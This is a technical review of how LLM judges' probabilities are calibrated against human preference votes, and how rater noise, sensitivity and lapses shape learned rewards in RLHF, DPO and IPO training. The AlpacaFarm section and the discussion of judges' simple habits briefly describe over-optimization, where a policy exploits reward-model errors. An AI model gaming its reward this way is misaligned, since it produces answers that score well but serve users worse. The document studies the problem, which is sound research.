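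Expected calibration error (ECE) suits preference data because it pools pairs, so it needs only one vote per pair. But pooling can hide large errors. If first answers win 60% of all votes, a judge that gives the first answer a 60% probability on every pair has an ECE of zero, even if the first answer's true vote share is 90% on half the pairs and 30% on the other half. The squared error between the judge's probability and each pair's vote share would reveal these errors, but estimating that share takes many votes per pair.

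The Brier score is a useful compromise. It is the average squared difference between the probability and a single vote, counted as 1 or 0. If a share s of people prefer A and the judge gives A a probability p, the expected score is

(p − s)² + s(1 − s)

The second term is the noise in the vote itself, which is the same for every judge. So with enough pairs, the judge with the lower Brier score is closer to the true vote shares, even with one vote per pair.

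### Overconfidence and how to reduce it

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares stated numbers with token probabilities on 490 pairs.

| Range of the probability for A | Stated number: average | A won | Token probability: average | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
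| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average gap is 12 points for stated numbers and 27 for token probabilities. This average counts every range equally, however few pairs are in it. If most token probabilities are close to 0 or 100%, as the averages of 3% and 98% suggest, their ECE would be even higher when weighted by the number of pairs in each range.

Judges can also be very overconfident when they state a probability. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), judges such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 mostly gave confidences of 90–100% but were right much less often. GPT-4o's expected calibration error was between 39 and 47 points, depending on how the researchers obtained the probability. Mistral-Nemo's reached 74 points, which for an overconfident judge means being right at most 26% of the time. Random guessing between two answers would be right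 about half the time, so the scoring presumably required more than one correct pick per pair.

Models are also overconfident about their own answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The gap grew on harder questions because confidence fell less than accuracy, a pattern psychologists had already found in people. If judges behave similarly on close pairs, their probabilities will be most exaggerated where people are most divided.

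A simple remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the judge's log-odds by a number T fitted to human labels. For example, a T of 8.7 would turn the 98% in the last row into the observed 61%. It would also turn the 3% in the first row into 40%, which is closer to the observed 31%. Qian and colleagues tested a version that fits a separate T for each judge and each criterion, choosing the value with the lowest ECE against human judgments. Constitutional AI used a cruder fix for overconfident probabilities, clamping them towards the middle.

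Temperature scaling can't reverse a judge's verdicts or change which pairs have the lowest confidence, so it can't correct a judge that has high confidence on pairs where human raters split and low confidence on pairs where they agree.

### Calibration where people disagree

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues against calibrating to the majority on questions where people inherently disagree. On the pairs that split 60/40, a judge that predicted every vote share exactly would give the majority answer 60%, but the test would count that answer as correct every time, so the judge would be off by 40 points. Training it to pass would remove its information about the minority.

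Calibration is still meaningful for preferences, even when no answer is correct. Baan and colleagues propose comparing a model's probabilities with the human votes on each item, including how often people chose each label, how the labels rank and how spread out the votes are. A judge can then be right or wrong about how people voted.

The votes still need interpretation because the same opinions can produce different vote splits. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in how people interpret the task, mistakes, and having to choose one option when several seem reasonable. Suppose 30% of people find only answer A acceptable, 30% only B, and 40% either. If people in the last group choose at random, the vote is 50/50, but if they all pick A to save time,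 it is 70/30 in favor of A.

Ignoring this can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings.

If a developer wants a judge to reproduce the training data that people would have supplied, the judge should match their actual votes, including mistakes and arbitrary choices. A developer who wants to learn what people think of the answers first has to remove the effects of those mistakes and arbitrary choices, which requires asking some raters to list every option they consider reasonable.

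### Using more than the most likely score

A judge that scores answers from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each score, but developers usually keep only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 60% and a 4 with 40%, and another answer a 7 with 55% and an 8 with 45%. The most likely score is 7 for both, so the two answers tie. But the second answer's mean score is much higher, at 7.45 compared with 5.8.

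*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's distribution with its most likely value, using GPT-4o and three small open-weight judges. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, mainly because it broke ties. It also gave better probabilities, reducing the squared error against average human votes from 0.145 to 0.097 when GPT-4o scored MT-Bench answers separately and without written reasoning.

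The judges' distributions were narrower when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. When GPT-4o compared two MT-Bench answers directly, the standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it. Once a judge has written that one answer is more accurate, its verdict is almost determined. The judges reasoned only once per prompt, so the researchers could not measure how often different reasoning would have led to a different verdict.

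Reasoning can make a judge better at choosing winners but worse at giving probabilities. On the MT-Bench pairs where people were unanimous, GPT-4o picked the human favourite 87.3% of the time with reasoning and 85.9% without. But over all pairs, including contested ones, the squared error of its probabilities was higher with reasoning (0.136) than without (0.101). For Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning improved both measures.

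Even when a judge scores without reasoning, the spread of its scores is only weakly related to human disagreement. On MT-Bench pairs with several human votes, the correlation between GPT-4o's spread and the human spread was between 0.24 and 0.27. Wang and colleagues also found that using the full distribution instead of a single value hardly improved the match with how people's votes split. The gains from using the mean therefore come mostly from measuring the judge's own preference more finely.

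### Asking a judge to predict the split

Ni and colleagues asked models directly what proportion of people would choose each label. They used five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers (from HelpSteer2). The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

Stated proportions were closer to the human split than proportions from repeated sampling in more than 90% of comparisons, while sampling was better at identifying the majority label. But in the sampling condition, the researchers asked ten times for the most likely human label, not for the proportions. A perfect model would give the majority label every time. The sampled proportions therefore measure the model's confidence about which label is the majority, although the researchers compared them with vote shares.

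The effect of reasoning depended on how the models learned it. Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step brought their predictions closer to the human split in 70% of comparisons on the most contested items. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and its smaller versions learned by imitating its outputs. These reasoning models came closer to the human split than chat models built on the same base in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where the two kinds of model diverged and found that the reasoning models usually predicted as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models took more account of people's different backgrounds.

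This result is weaker than it looks because the contested items favor any model that answers close to 50%. The researchers selected items on which the minority had between a third and half of the votes, so a program that always answered 50% would be off by at most 17 points. On the chatbot preferences, chat models were off by an average of 27 points without reasoning and 20 with it, and reasoning models were off by 24. The best single result, an error of 18 points, was still worse than always answering 50%.

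On randomly chosen items, where people mostly agree, the reasoning models were closer to the human split in 62% of comparisons. The evidence therefore suggests that their training makes them give more extreme probabilities, which brings them closer to the human split on clear items and further from it on contested ones. It doesn't show that they are worse at identifying contested items. On the random chatbot preferences, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged only 0.14 to 0.18 for every kind of model.

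Ni and colleagues also discuss a study in which the same kind of reasoning training made models' confidence in their own answers more accurate. The findings are compatible, because a model can get better at estimating whether its answers are right without getting better at predicting how human votes will split.

A newer model has the same problem. In August 2026, Lail asked GPT-5.6-terra to predict how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neither. On average, about 23% of the predicted votes would have to change to match the real ones, while two random halves of the same people differed by only about 8%. The model's stated confidence averaged 90 out of 100 and was almost unrelated to its error.

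Lail also had the model predict the rolls of three-sided dice from descriptions of the dice. With no information about a die's bias, its confidence averaged 91. When the description revealed the bias and its predictions were nearly perfect, its confidence was 15. The high score may have reflected confidence that an even split was the sensible guess, rather than that the die was fair.

### Winners, margins and uncertainty

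*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four general-purpose models with the three to five people who had labelled the emotions in each of 2,000 Reddit comments. The researchers sampled each model 40 times per comment at several temperatures. The spread of a model's labels correlated only weakly with the spread of the human labels, at 0.20 to 0.24. The correlation was 0.47 for a small model trained on the same collection of comments, but that model may have seen some of the test comments in training.

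Higher temperatures made the models' labels more varied and brought them closer to the human proportions overall. But GPT-5.4-mini's uncertainty did not track human uncertainty any better at a temperature of 1 than at 0. Extra randomness adds variation to all the labels, including those for comments that people find clear. Correcting the probabilities afterwards with human data reduced the distance from the human proportions by up to 14%.

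The paper's title slightly overstates how well the models did. The models matched people well on emotions with obvious wording, such as gratitude, but poorly on ones that depend on context, such as approval. They also differed substantially from people on comments where every annotator had chosen the same emotion, so uncertainty was only part of the problem.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found a similar weakness with preferences. They collected judgments of 720 pairs of chatbot answers from 33 students, who chose the better answer and marked it as a little or much better. Models' labels correlated moderately with the students' choice of winner but agreed poorly on how much better it was, which is a serious weakness for soft labels because they are meant to convey the size of the difference.

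The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and many of their labels came from how predictable each answer was to the model, not from an explicit judgment. The human margins were also noisy, with two people's verdicts, including the margin, agreeing at only 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This limits how well any model could match them.

### Training judges to match vote shares

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small judges, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write down the share of voters who would prefer the second answer. For one version, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and trained the judge to reproduce the observed share. For another, they used one vote on each of 50,000 pairs and reinforcement learning, with the reward

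1 − (p − y)²

where p is the judge's probability and y is 1 if the voter preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise. This reward is highest on average when p equals the true vote share. If 70% of voters prefer the second answer, a judge that states 70% earns 0.79 on average, while one that states 100% earns 0.70. The judge can therefore learn to predict shares without ever seeing more than one vote on a pair.

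In the table, squared error measures how far the judge's probability is from the share of ten votes on each test pair, and agreement is how often the judge picks the majority's answer.

| Method | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: ECE | Gemma: agreement | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 79% | 0.157 | 0.169 | 72% |
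| Repeated sampling, 30 runs | 0.122 | 0.137 | 79% | 0.184 | 0.208 | 73% |
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 81% | 0.178 | 0.210 | 74% |
| Token probabilities, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 81% | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74% |
| Trained on ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83% | 0.114 | 0.134 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87% | 0.089 | 0.102 | 86% |

Reinforcement learning gave the lowest squared error and the highest agreement with the majority for both judges. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced squared error from the token-probability baseline by about 80% as much as reinforcement learning did for Gemma, and about 70% as much for Qwen. For Gemma, it also gave a slightly lower ECE than reinforcement learning. But temperature scaling left agreement almost unchanged, while reinforcement learning raised it by 6 to 12 points.

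The ECE figures probably measure how well a judge's confidence matches the majority verdict. Li and colleagues also report Brier scores, which exceed the squared error by different amounts for different methods. If they had calculated both from all ten votes, the gap would be the same for every method, because it would come only from noise in the votes. The Brier scores therefore probably use the majority verdict. If the ECE does too, a judge could match the vote shares better and still have a higher ECE, as the trained Gemma does.

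Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders on 90% of pairs after reinforcement learning, up from 65% with token probabilities. Some of this gain probably comes from the training data, which included each pair in both orders.

Li and colleagues conclude that many pairs with one vote each are a better use of a fixed budget than fewer pairs with ten votes each. This would support the usual practice of collecting one vote per pair in preference datasets. But the two versions also used different training methods, so the advantage may not come from the data.

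The main limitation is that all the training votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which adopted a randomly chosen persona for each vote, rather than from people. The judges learned to predict how one AI model's verdicts vary when it imitates different people, and that variation may be a poor guide to real disagreement. In a separate test on 1,000 pairs with three human votes each, the Gemma judge trained with this reward agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That test counted only majority verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the judge's probabilities match how people split.

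## How the raters' choice curve shapes the learned reward

The probability that a rater, human or AI, chooses one answer over another determines how large the learned rewards are. Those rewards determine how far training moves the language model. Both effects are simple enough to calculate.

### From choices to rewards

Over many votes on a pair, the average logistic loss has slope σ(s) − p, where s is the gap between the two scores and p is the first answer's share of the votes. The loss is lowest where this slope is zero, which is when s equals ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the raters' choices. If the raters' choice curve is σ(κ·d), where d is the quality gap and κ is their sensitivity to it, the log-odds are κ·d. A judge three times as sensitive as the human raters therefore produces reward gaps three times as large, even if it agrees with them on the size of every quality gap.

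### From rewards to the trained model

The next stage trains the language model to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) for the starting model, or reference policy. Training maximizes

average reward − τ·KL(π, π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best model by this standard is

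π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/τ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a short proof. Dividing the objective by τ and rearranging it gives ln Z − KL(π, π*). Z doesn't depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*.

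For two answers A and B with a quality gap of d, the reward gap is κ·d and the formula becomes

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · e^(κ·d/τ)

Only the ratio κ/τ matters, so tripling the raters' sensitivity has the same effect as dividing τ by three. The table shows two answers that the reference policy gives equally often, with d = 1 and τ = 1.

| Sensitivity κ | Reward gap | Trained model gives the better answer | KL divergence from the reference | τ that would restore 73% |
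|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 0.50 | 3 |

With τ = 1 and equally likely answers, the trained model gives the better answer exactly as often as the raters picked it. With a weaker penalty, it gives the better answer more often than they did. At τ = 0.1, even raters with κ = 1 produce a model that gives the better answer more than 99.99% of the time, so a more sensitive judge makes no visible difference at this gap. For a gap of 0.1, however, the rates are again 73% at κ = 1 and 95% at κ = 3. The raters' sensitivity matters most for gaps of about τ/κ, so when τ is small, it mainly affects pairs of answers that are close in quality. A larger κ also magnifies the judge's consistent errors, because its mistaken preferences enter the reward on the same scale as its correct ones.

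The calculation is the same for direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaces the reward gap in the logistic loss with τ times the change in the two answers' log-odds from the reference policy to the trained model. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe both methods in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* and note that in theory they have the same optimal policy.

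### A judge that never varies

If a judge picks the better answer every time, the log-odds are infinite, and so is e^(gap/τ) for any τ. The trained model should then never give the worse answer, however slight the difference and however strong the penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that the penalty gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic. They define a preference probability as the share of people who would prefer an answer, so replacing those people with one perfectly consistent judge turns every share into 0 or 100%.

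Too few human votes can have the same effect. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three voters will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single vote is always unanimous. Human labels still tend to keep scores finite, because the reward model pools similar pairs and people's votes on those pairs conflict. A consistent judge's verdicts conflict only where the network can't predict them. If the judge always picks the longer answer, the network can learn that rule exactly and its scores keep growing. If the judge responds to subtle errors that the network can't detect, its verdicts are effectively random for training and the scores stay small. Training therefore probably magnifies the judge's simplest habits most.

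In practice, training stops while the scores are still finite. Each step increases the gap s in proportion to 1 − σ(s), which is roughly e^(−s) once s is large, so every further 2.3 points takes about ten times as many steps as the previous 2.3. The final gap therefore depends on both how long the developer trained the network and how much better the answer is.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this underfitting protects the two-stage method. If the reward model stops at a finite gap, the KL penalty can still affect the policy in the second stage. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. One of their experiments had three possible answers and one vote per pair, with the first answer beating both others and the second beating the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave the first answer practically every time at every value of τ they tried. The example is tiny,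 and developers can stop DPO early, but a dataset with one hard label per pair has the same structure.

Near-certain preferences also make predictions for other pairs unstable. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example in which A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. Two reward models learn the first figure slightly wrong, one as 98.01% and the other as 99.99%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model predicts that A beats B 50% of the time and the second predicts 99.5% (the paper gives 96%). When a judge's choices hardly vary, most of the training data consists of near-certain preferences, where a tiny difference in probability corresponds to a large difference in reward.

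### A loss with a bounded target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. Raising a win rate from 50% to 73% adds one point to the reward, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. They propose maximizing the win rate itself, measured against answers from a fixed comparison model, with the same KL penalty. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the penalty always keeps some force. They call the method identity preference optimization (IPO). Its loss for each labelled pair is

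(h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is the change in the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. DPO keeps pushing h upwards, while IPO pushes it towards a fixed target and pulls it back if it overshoots.

If an answer wins a share p of the votes on a pair, the average IPO loss is lowest at h = (p − 1/2)/τ. The table uses this formula to compare how the two losses respond to a more sensitive judge, again with two equally likely answers and a gap of 1. For IPO, τ is 0.23 so that both methods start from 73%.

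| Raters | Win rate of the better answer | Trained model gives it, logistic loss | Trained model gives it, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| κ = 3 | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| Never vary | 100% | 100% | 90% |

IPO limits the effect of a less noisy judge but doesn't remove it. On close pairs, p − 1/2 is approximately κ·d/4, so tripling κ still triples the change in log-odds.

IPO also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes it for setting the same target for every pair, which amplifies the signal from pairs with a small reward gap and dampens it for pairs with a large one. With noisy raters, this objection is only partly right, because contradictory votes lower the average target. A pair that splits 75/25 gets half the target of a unanimous one. With a judge that never varies, the objection holds fully, because a pair that differs by a corrected comma and a pair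 that differs by a corrected dangerous dose both get a target of 1/(2τ).

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes another criticism of IPO, that it controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Suppose there are three possible answers and raters compare only the first two. The loss fixes how often the trained model gives the first relative to the second, but the third can have any probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge this for answers that never appear in the comparisons, which include most of the answers a language model could give.

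### When the curve changes shape

A constant κ scales all the reward gaps by the same factor, so a developer can correct for it by changing τ. A difference in the choice curve's shape is more harmful because it changes the relative sizes of the gaps.

Suppose raters with κ = 1 and a lapse rate of 10% compare every answer with the same standard answer, which has a quality of zero. They never choose an answer more than 95% of the time, so the log-odds of their choices can't exceed ln 19, or 2.94.

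| Quality of the answer | Learned reward, no lapses | Learned reward, 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.00 | 2.90 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| −1 | −1.00 | −0.89 |

Now suppose the language model can answer a hard question in two ways. It can give a cautious outline, which always has a quality of 2, or attempt a full solution, which has a quality of 6 half the time and −1 otherwise. The full solution has the higher average quality, at 2.5. Without lapses, it also has the higher average reward, even if κ were 3 (7.5 against 6). With the ceiling, the outline has a reward of 1.68 and the full solution averages 1.01, so training teaches the model to give the outline. The learned reward still ranks all three possible answers correctly, but training favors the worse option because it averages rewards over outcomes that the model can't tell apart in advance.

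Raising κ to 3 under the same ceiling makes things worse, giving 2.90 for the outline and 0.33 for the full solution. The good answers all end up close to the ceiling, while the poor one falls further. A change in sensitivity is therefore harmless only if the rest of the curve stretches with it.

The floor has the opposite effect on rare disasters. Suppose one answer always has a quality of 1, while another way of answering gives 2 nine times out of ten and −10 otherwise. The second has a lower average quality (0.8), but with 10% lapses its average learned reward is 1.22, compared with 0.89 for the first. Raters who lapse can therefore make a model too cautious when the extreme outcomes are good and too reckless when they are bad. An AI judge with fewer lapses would reduce both distortions, which is an argument for less noisy labels.

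These figures assume that every answer is compared with one standard answer. If the dataset links good answers to poor ones through many close pairs, the small gaps can add up to a large one and the ceiling matters less. The best pairs for learning the reward distances between answers differ from the best pairs for learning their order. Sun and colleagues conclude from their error bounds that accurate distances need comparisons between answers of similar quality. But they also show that larger gaps lead to more correct labels, and they recommend comparing answers to different questions partly for that reason.

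In simulations, assuming the wrong curve can seriously hurt training. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports control experiments in which the simulated raters followed a linear curve while most of the training methods assumed a logistic one. Performance dropped significantly for most methods, including DPO and the two-stage method with a reward model. A method that used only the sign of the estimated preference did about as well as before. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* learns the policy without specifying a curve. It assumes that choices depend on the two answers only through a single number, which can be computed from the policy's probabilities.

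### Noise as a measure of strength

Noise in human choices can also be useful. If people choose almost at random when they hardly care and reliably when they care a lot, how consistently they choose shows how strong their preferences are. A rater who always picks the favourite makes the same choices whether the preference is weak or strong.

Suppose 60 people prefer answer A by 0.1 and 40 prefer answer B by 0.9, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible answer to 1 for the best. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. The table shows how the votes split if each person's choices follow a logistic curve.

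| Each person's sensitivity κ | Share of votes for A | Share of votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 57% |
| 5 | 38% | 62% |
| 10 | 44% | 56% |
| 20 | 53% | 47% |
| Never vary | 60% | 40% |

When sensitivity (κ) is low, the 60 people with a weak preference vote almost at random, so their votes largely cancel out and B wins. Once κ passes about 16, they vote for A reliably enough to outvote the other group, and A wins although it is worse on average.

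*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory. Utility is how much a user values an answer, from 0 to 1. The paper defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half of the best possible average utility.

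If all raters have the same utilities, the noise gives away everything. With enough votes, the Bradley–Terry fit recovers the utilities up to a constant, and the distortion is 1. If raters differ and always choose their favourite, voting rules do badly, and even the best randomized rule has a distortion that grows at least with the square root of the number of possible answers. With logistic noise, the limit no longer depends on the number of answers. But when each rater votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

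(κ/2)·(1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ))

This is 1.08 for κ = 1, 1.66 for κ = 3 and 5.00 for κ = 10. The loss comes from the bend in the logistic curve, since doubling a strong preference adds less to the vote than doubling a weak one. For example, suppose κ is 3 and 10% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 90% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.067. Every comparison then splits 50/50, so no number of votes can identify the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the others.

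Training a reward model and optimizing it without a KL penalty amounts to choosing the answer with the highest win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the expression above. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) also prove a bound of twice the expression, which is lower when κ is above about 3.8. At κ = 10, the bound falls from 25 to 10.

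A limit on the KL divergence can make the worst case much worse. In a construction by Gölz and colleagues, most people love answer C and mildly like A, while a tiny minority loves only B. Nearly all comparisons involve C, which beats both A and B. The minority's votes give B a slightly better record against C than A has, so B receives the higher reward. If the reference policy almost never gives C, and the KL limit stops the trained policy from giving it much more often, training favors B over A even though hardly anyone wants B. The distortion grows exponentially with κ. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in a head-to-head vote. It avoids this exponential growth and achieves the lower limit given by the formula.

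Haghtalab also co-wrote a partial rebuttal, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, with Oko, Ulichney and others. They analyse the two-stage method with a cap on the rewards and find that it comes close to the best possible average when the compared answers come from the same distribution as the reference policy's answers. When the distributions differ, they find that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The exponential result therefore describes an unusual dataset.

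### The premises behind useful noise

The argument that noise measures strength holds only if the randomness comes from within each person and shrinks as the person cares more. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people kept strong preferences more often than slight ones, fits this. But people also vote inconsistently on important differences that are hard to see, such as the medical error mentioned earlier, and lapses carry no information about strength.

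The theory also gives everyone the same sensitivity, κ. High sensitivity and strong preference have the same effect on votes, so if sensitivity differs between people, decisive people get more influence than they should.

Useful noise also increases the number of votes needed. In the example with 60 and 40 people, the worst-case formula gives the best result at the lowest possible κ, but at κ = 0.1 answer B wins only 50.7% of the votes. It would take nearly 18,000 votes for B's lead to exceed two standard errors, compared with about 200 at κ = 1. The distortion results don't account for this because they assume an unlimited number of votes.

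Asking each person more than once can recover what single votes hide. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that single votes reveal the average win probability, while the aim is to find the average utility, and the two can favour different answers. This happens in the table at κ = 20. If a person compares the same pair n times and picks the first answer W times, the obvious estimate of the utility gap is ln(W/(n − W))/κ. This is infinite when the person always picks the same answer. Aiyer and Shao replace it with

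(H(W) − H(n − W))/κ

where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m and H(0) = 0. With four votes out of four and κ = 1, the estimate is 2.08 instead of infinity. Its average error shrinks exponentially with n. To rank models whose average utilities differ by at least Δ, the number of repeats per person and task needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ.

Few datasets include such repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, fewer than three votes per person on average. The method also requires that κ is known and that the repeated choices are independent, but they aren't independent if people remember their first answer. If a rater always makes the same choice when a comparison is repeated, more repeats add no information.

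An AI judge could lose the information about how strongly people prefer an answer in two ways. If a developer has the judge imitate a different person for each vote, and it does so with less noise than the real people, the votes move down the table towards simple majority rule. If one judge always picks the majority's favourite, every label goes to A. But a judge can convey strength without noise. It could state how much better B is for the people who prefer it, or estimate the average utility of each answer directly. Its labels would then be only as good as its knowledge of how much people care, and it can't get that knowledge by counting its own random flips.

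### Uses that need only the order

Sun and colleagues reply that a reward model often doesn't need to measure how much better one answer is than another. As long as the choice curve rises from 50% as the gap grows, one can tell from enough votes which answer is better, whatever the curve's exact shape. A score that puts the answers in the right order, which they call order consistency, is enough to choose the best one. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict from each answer alone whether it wins its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the score.

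Their formal guarantee covers fewer cases than this simple argument, because it applies only when the learned ordering agrees with the raters' labels on more than 85% of pairs. In two of their own calculations, the labels are right only 67.5% and 77.8% of the time, so no model could reach that level of agreement. The guarantee is more likely to apply to a very consistent judge than to a typical group of people.

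Best-of-n sampling is the clearest case where the order of the scores is enough. The language model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Doubling all the scores, or compressing the high ones, doesn't change which is highest. There is also no choice between caution and a gamble, because the answers already exist when the reward model scores them. The same holds when a developer selects the best answer to each question as training data.

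Even here, a flat part of the curve can matter. With 10% lapses, answers with qualities of 5 and 6 have rewards of 2.82 and 2.90, so an error of 0.1 in the fitted scores can reverse their order. Best-of-n is meant to select answers in this range. A developer who keeps only answers above a fixed score, or who compares scores across questions, also needs more than the correct order within each question.

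Order consistency isn't enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because e^(r/τ) depends on the size of each reward. The order alone would be enough only if the penalty were zero and the model could identify the best answer in advance. Order consistency also doesn't address the concern about distortion, because Sun and colleagues assume that each answer has one true utility, so a majority for A means that A is better. In the example with 60 and 40 people, a reward model could reproduce the majority's order and still give the higher reward to the answer with the lower average utility.

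### Rescaling the rewards

For reinforcement learning, a simpler remedy is to divide the rewards by their standard deviation, as Ibarz and colleagues did when they rescaled theirs to a standard deviation of 0.05. If a judge's rewards are κ times the human ones, so is their standard deviation, and the division cancels κ exactly. Limiting the KL divergence directly, instead of fixing τ, has the same effect. In the first table, holding the divergence at 0.11 leads to 73% for every κ, because the matching value of τ rises in proportion to the rewards. Gölz and colleagues prove that penalizing the divergence is equivalent to limiting it, for a suitable choice of τ.

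Rescaling can't correct a change in the curve's shape. It shrinks both averages in the earlier example by the same factor, so the cautious outline still outscores the full solution. A single division also can't correct for a judge whose sensitivity varies between kinds of question. If the judge has κ = 3 on mathematics and κ = 1 on poetry, and people have the same κ on both, then for the same quality gap, training on the judge's labels moves the model's log-odds three times as far on mathematics as on poetry. Such differences are plausible, because the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were more consistent on factual questions than on users' questions.

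A developer can cancel a κ that differs between questions by dividing each question's rewards by their standard deviation. This also enlarges trivial differences when all the answers to a question are about equally good. With only two answers, each reward is exactly one standard deviation from their mean, so the rescaled gap is 2 whether the original gap was 0.01 or 10.

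## Training experiments with human and AI labels

Based on the calculations so far, less noisy labels should stretch the learned reward and lapses should compress it. Few experiments come close to testing whether this matters in practice, which would require training the same model separately on human and AI labels and having people compare the results.

### AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct historical test. It introduced a cheap simulation of human feedback for developing training methods and checked it against real human labels. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, and had it write two answers to each of 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers labelled the pairs, and GPT-4 also labelled them using a single prompt at temperature zero. The researchers then collected labels from 13 simulated raters, based on GPT-4 and two older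 OpenAI models, and flipped 25% of those labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), but its labels were much less noisy. Dubois and colleagues measured variance, which they define as how often a label differs from the majority of three others from the same source. It was 0.35 for people, 0.10 for the GPT-4 prompt and 0.43 for the simulated raters with flips. GPT-4's remaining variance presumably came mostly from the order of the answers, which the researchers randomized.

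If people split the same way on every pair, a variance of 0.35 corresponds to a split of about 73 to 27. A single person then sides with most people about 73% of the time, and GPT-4's 65% agreement with the panels implies that it does too. But GPT-4 disagrees with most people on nearly the same pairs each time, while different people disagree on different pairs.

Dubois and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized the language model against it. With human labels, the answers improved at first and then got worse, even though their reward kept rising. This is over-optimization, which happens when a model exploits errors in the reward. The flipped labels from the simulated raters also produced over-optimization, but the plain GPT-4 labels did not.

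A further experiment with best-of-n sampling showed that the flips were the main cause of over-optimization. Adding them to the single GPT-4 prompt was enough to produce it, while using 13 raters without flips was not. Among the flip rates tested, over-optimization first appeared at 25% and was absent at 17.5%. This is probably because flips add errors to the reward model's scores, so as n grows, the highest-scoring answer is increasingly one that the reward model overrates.

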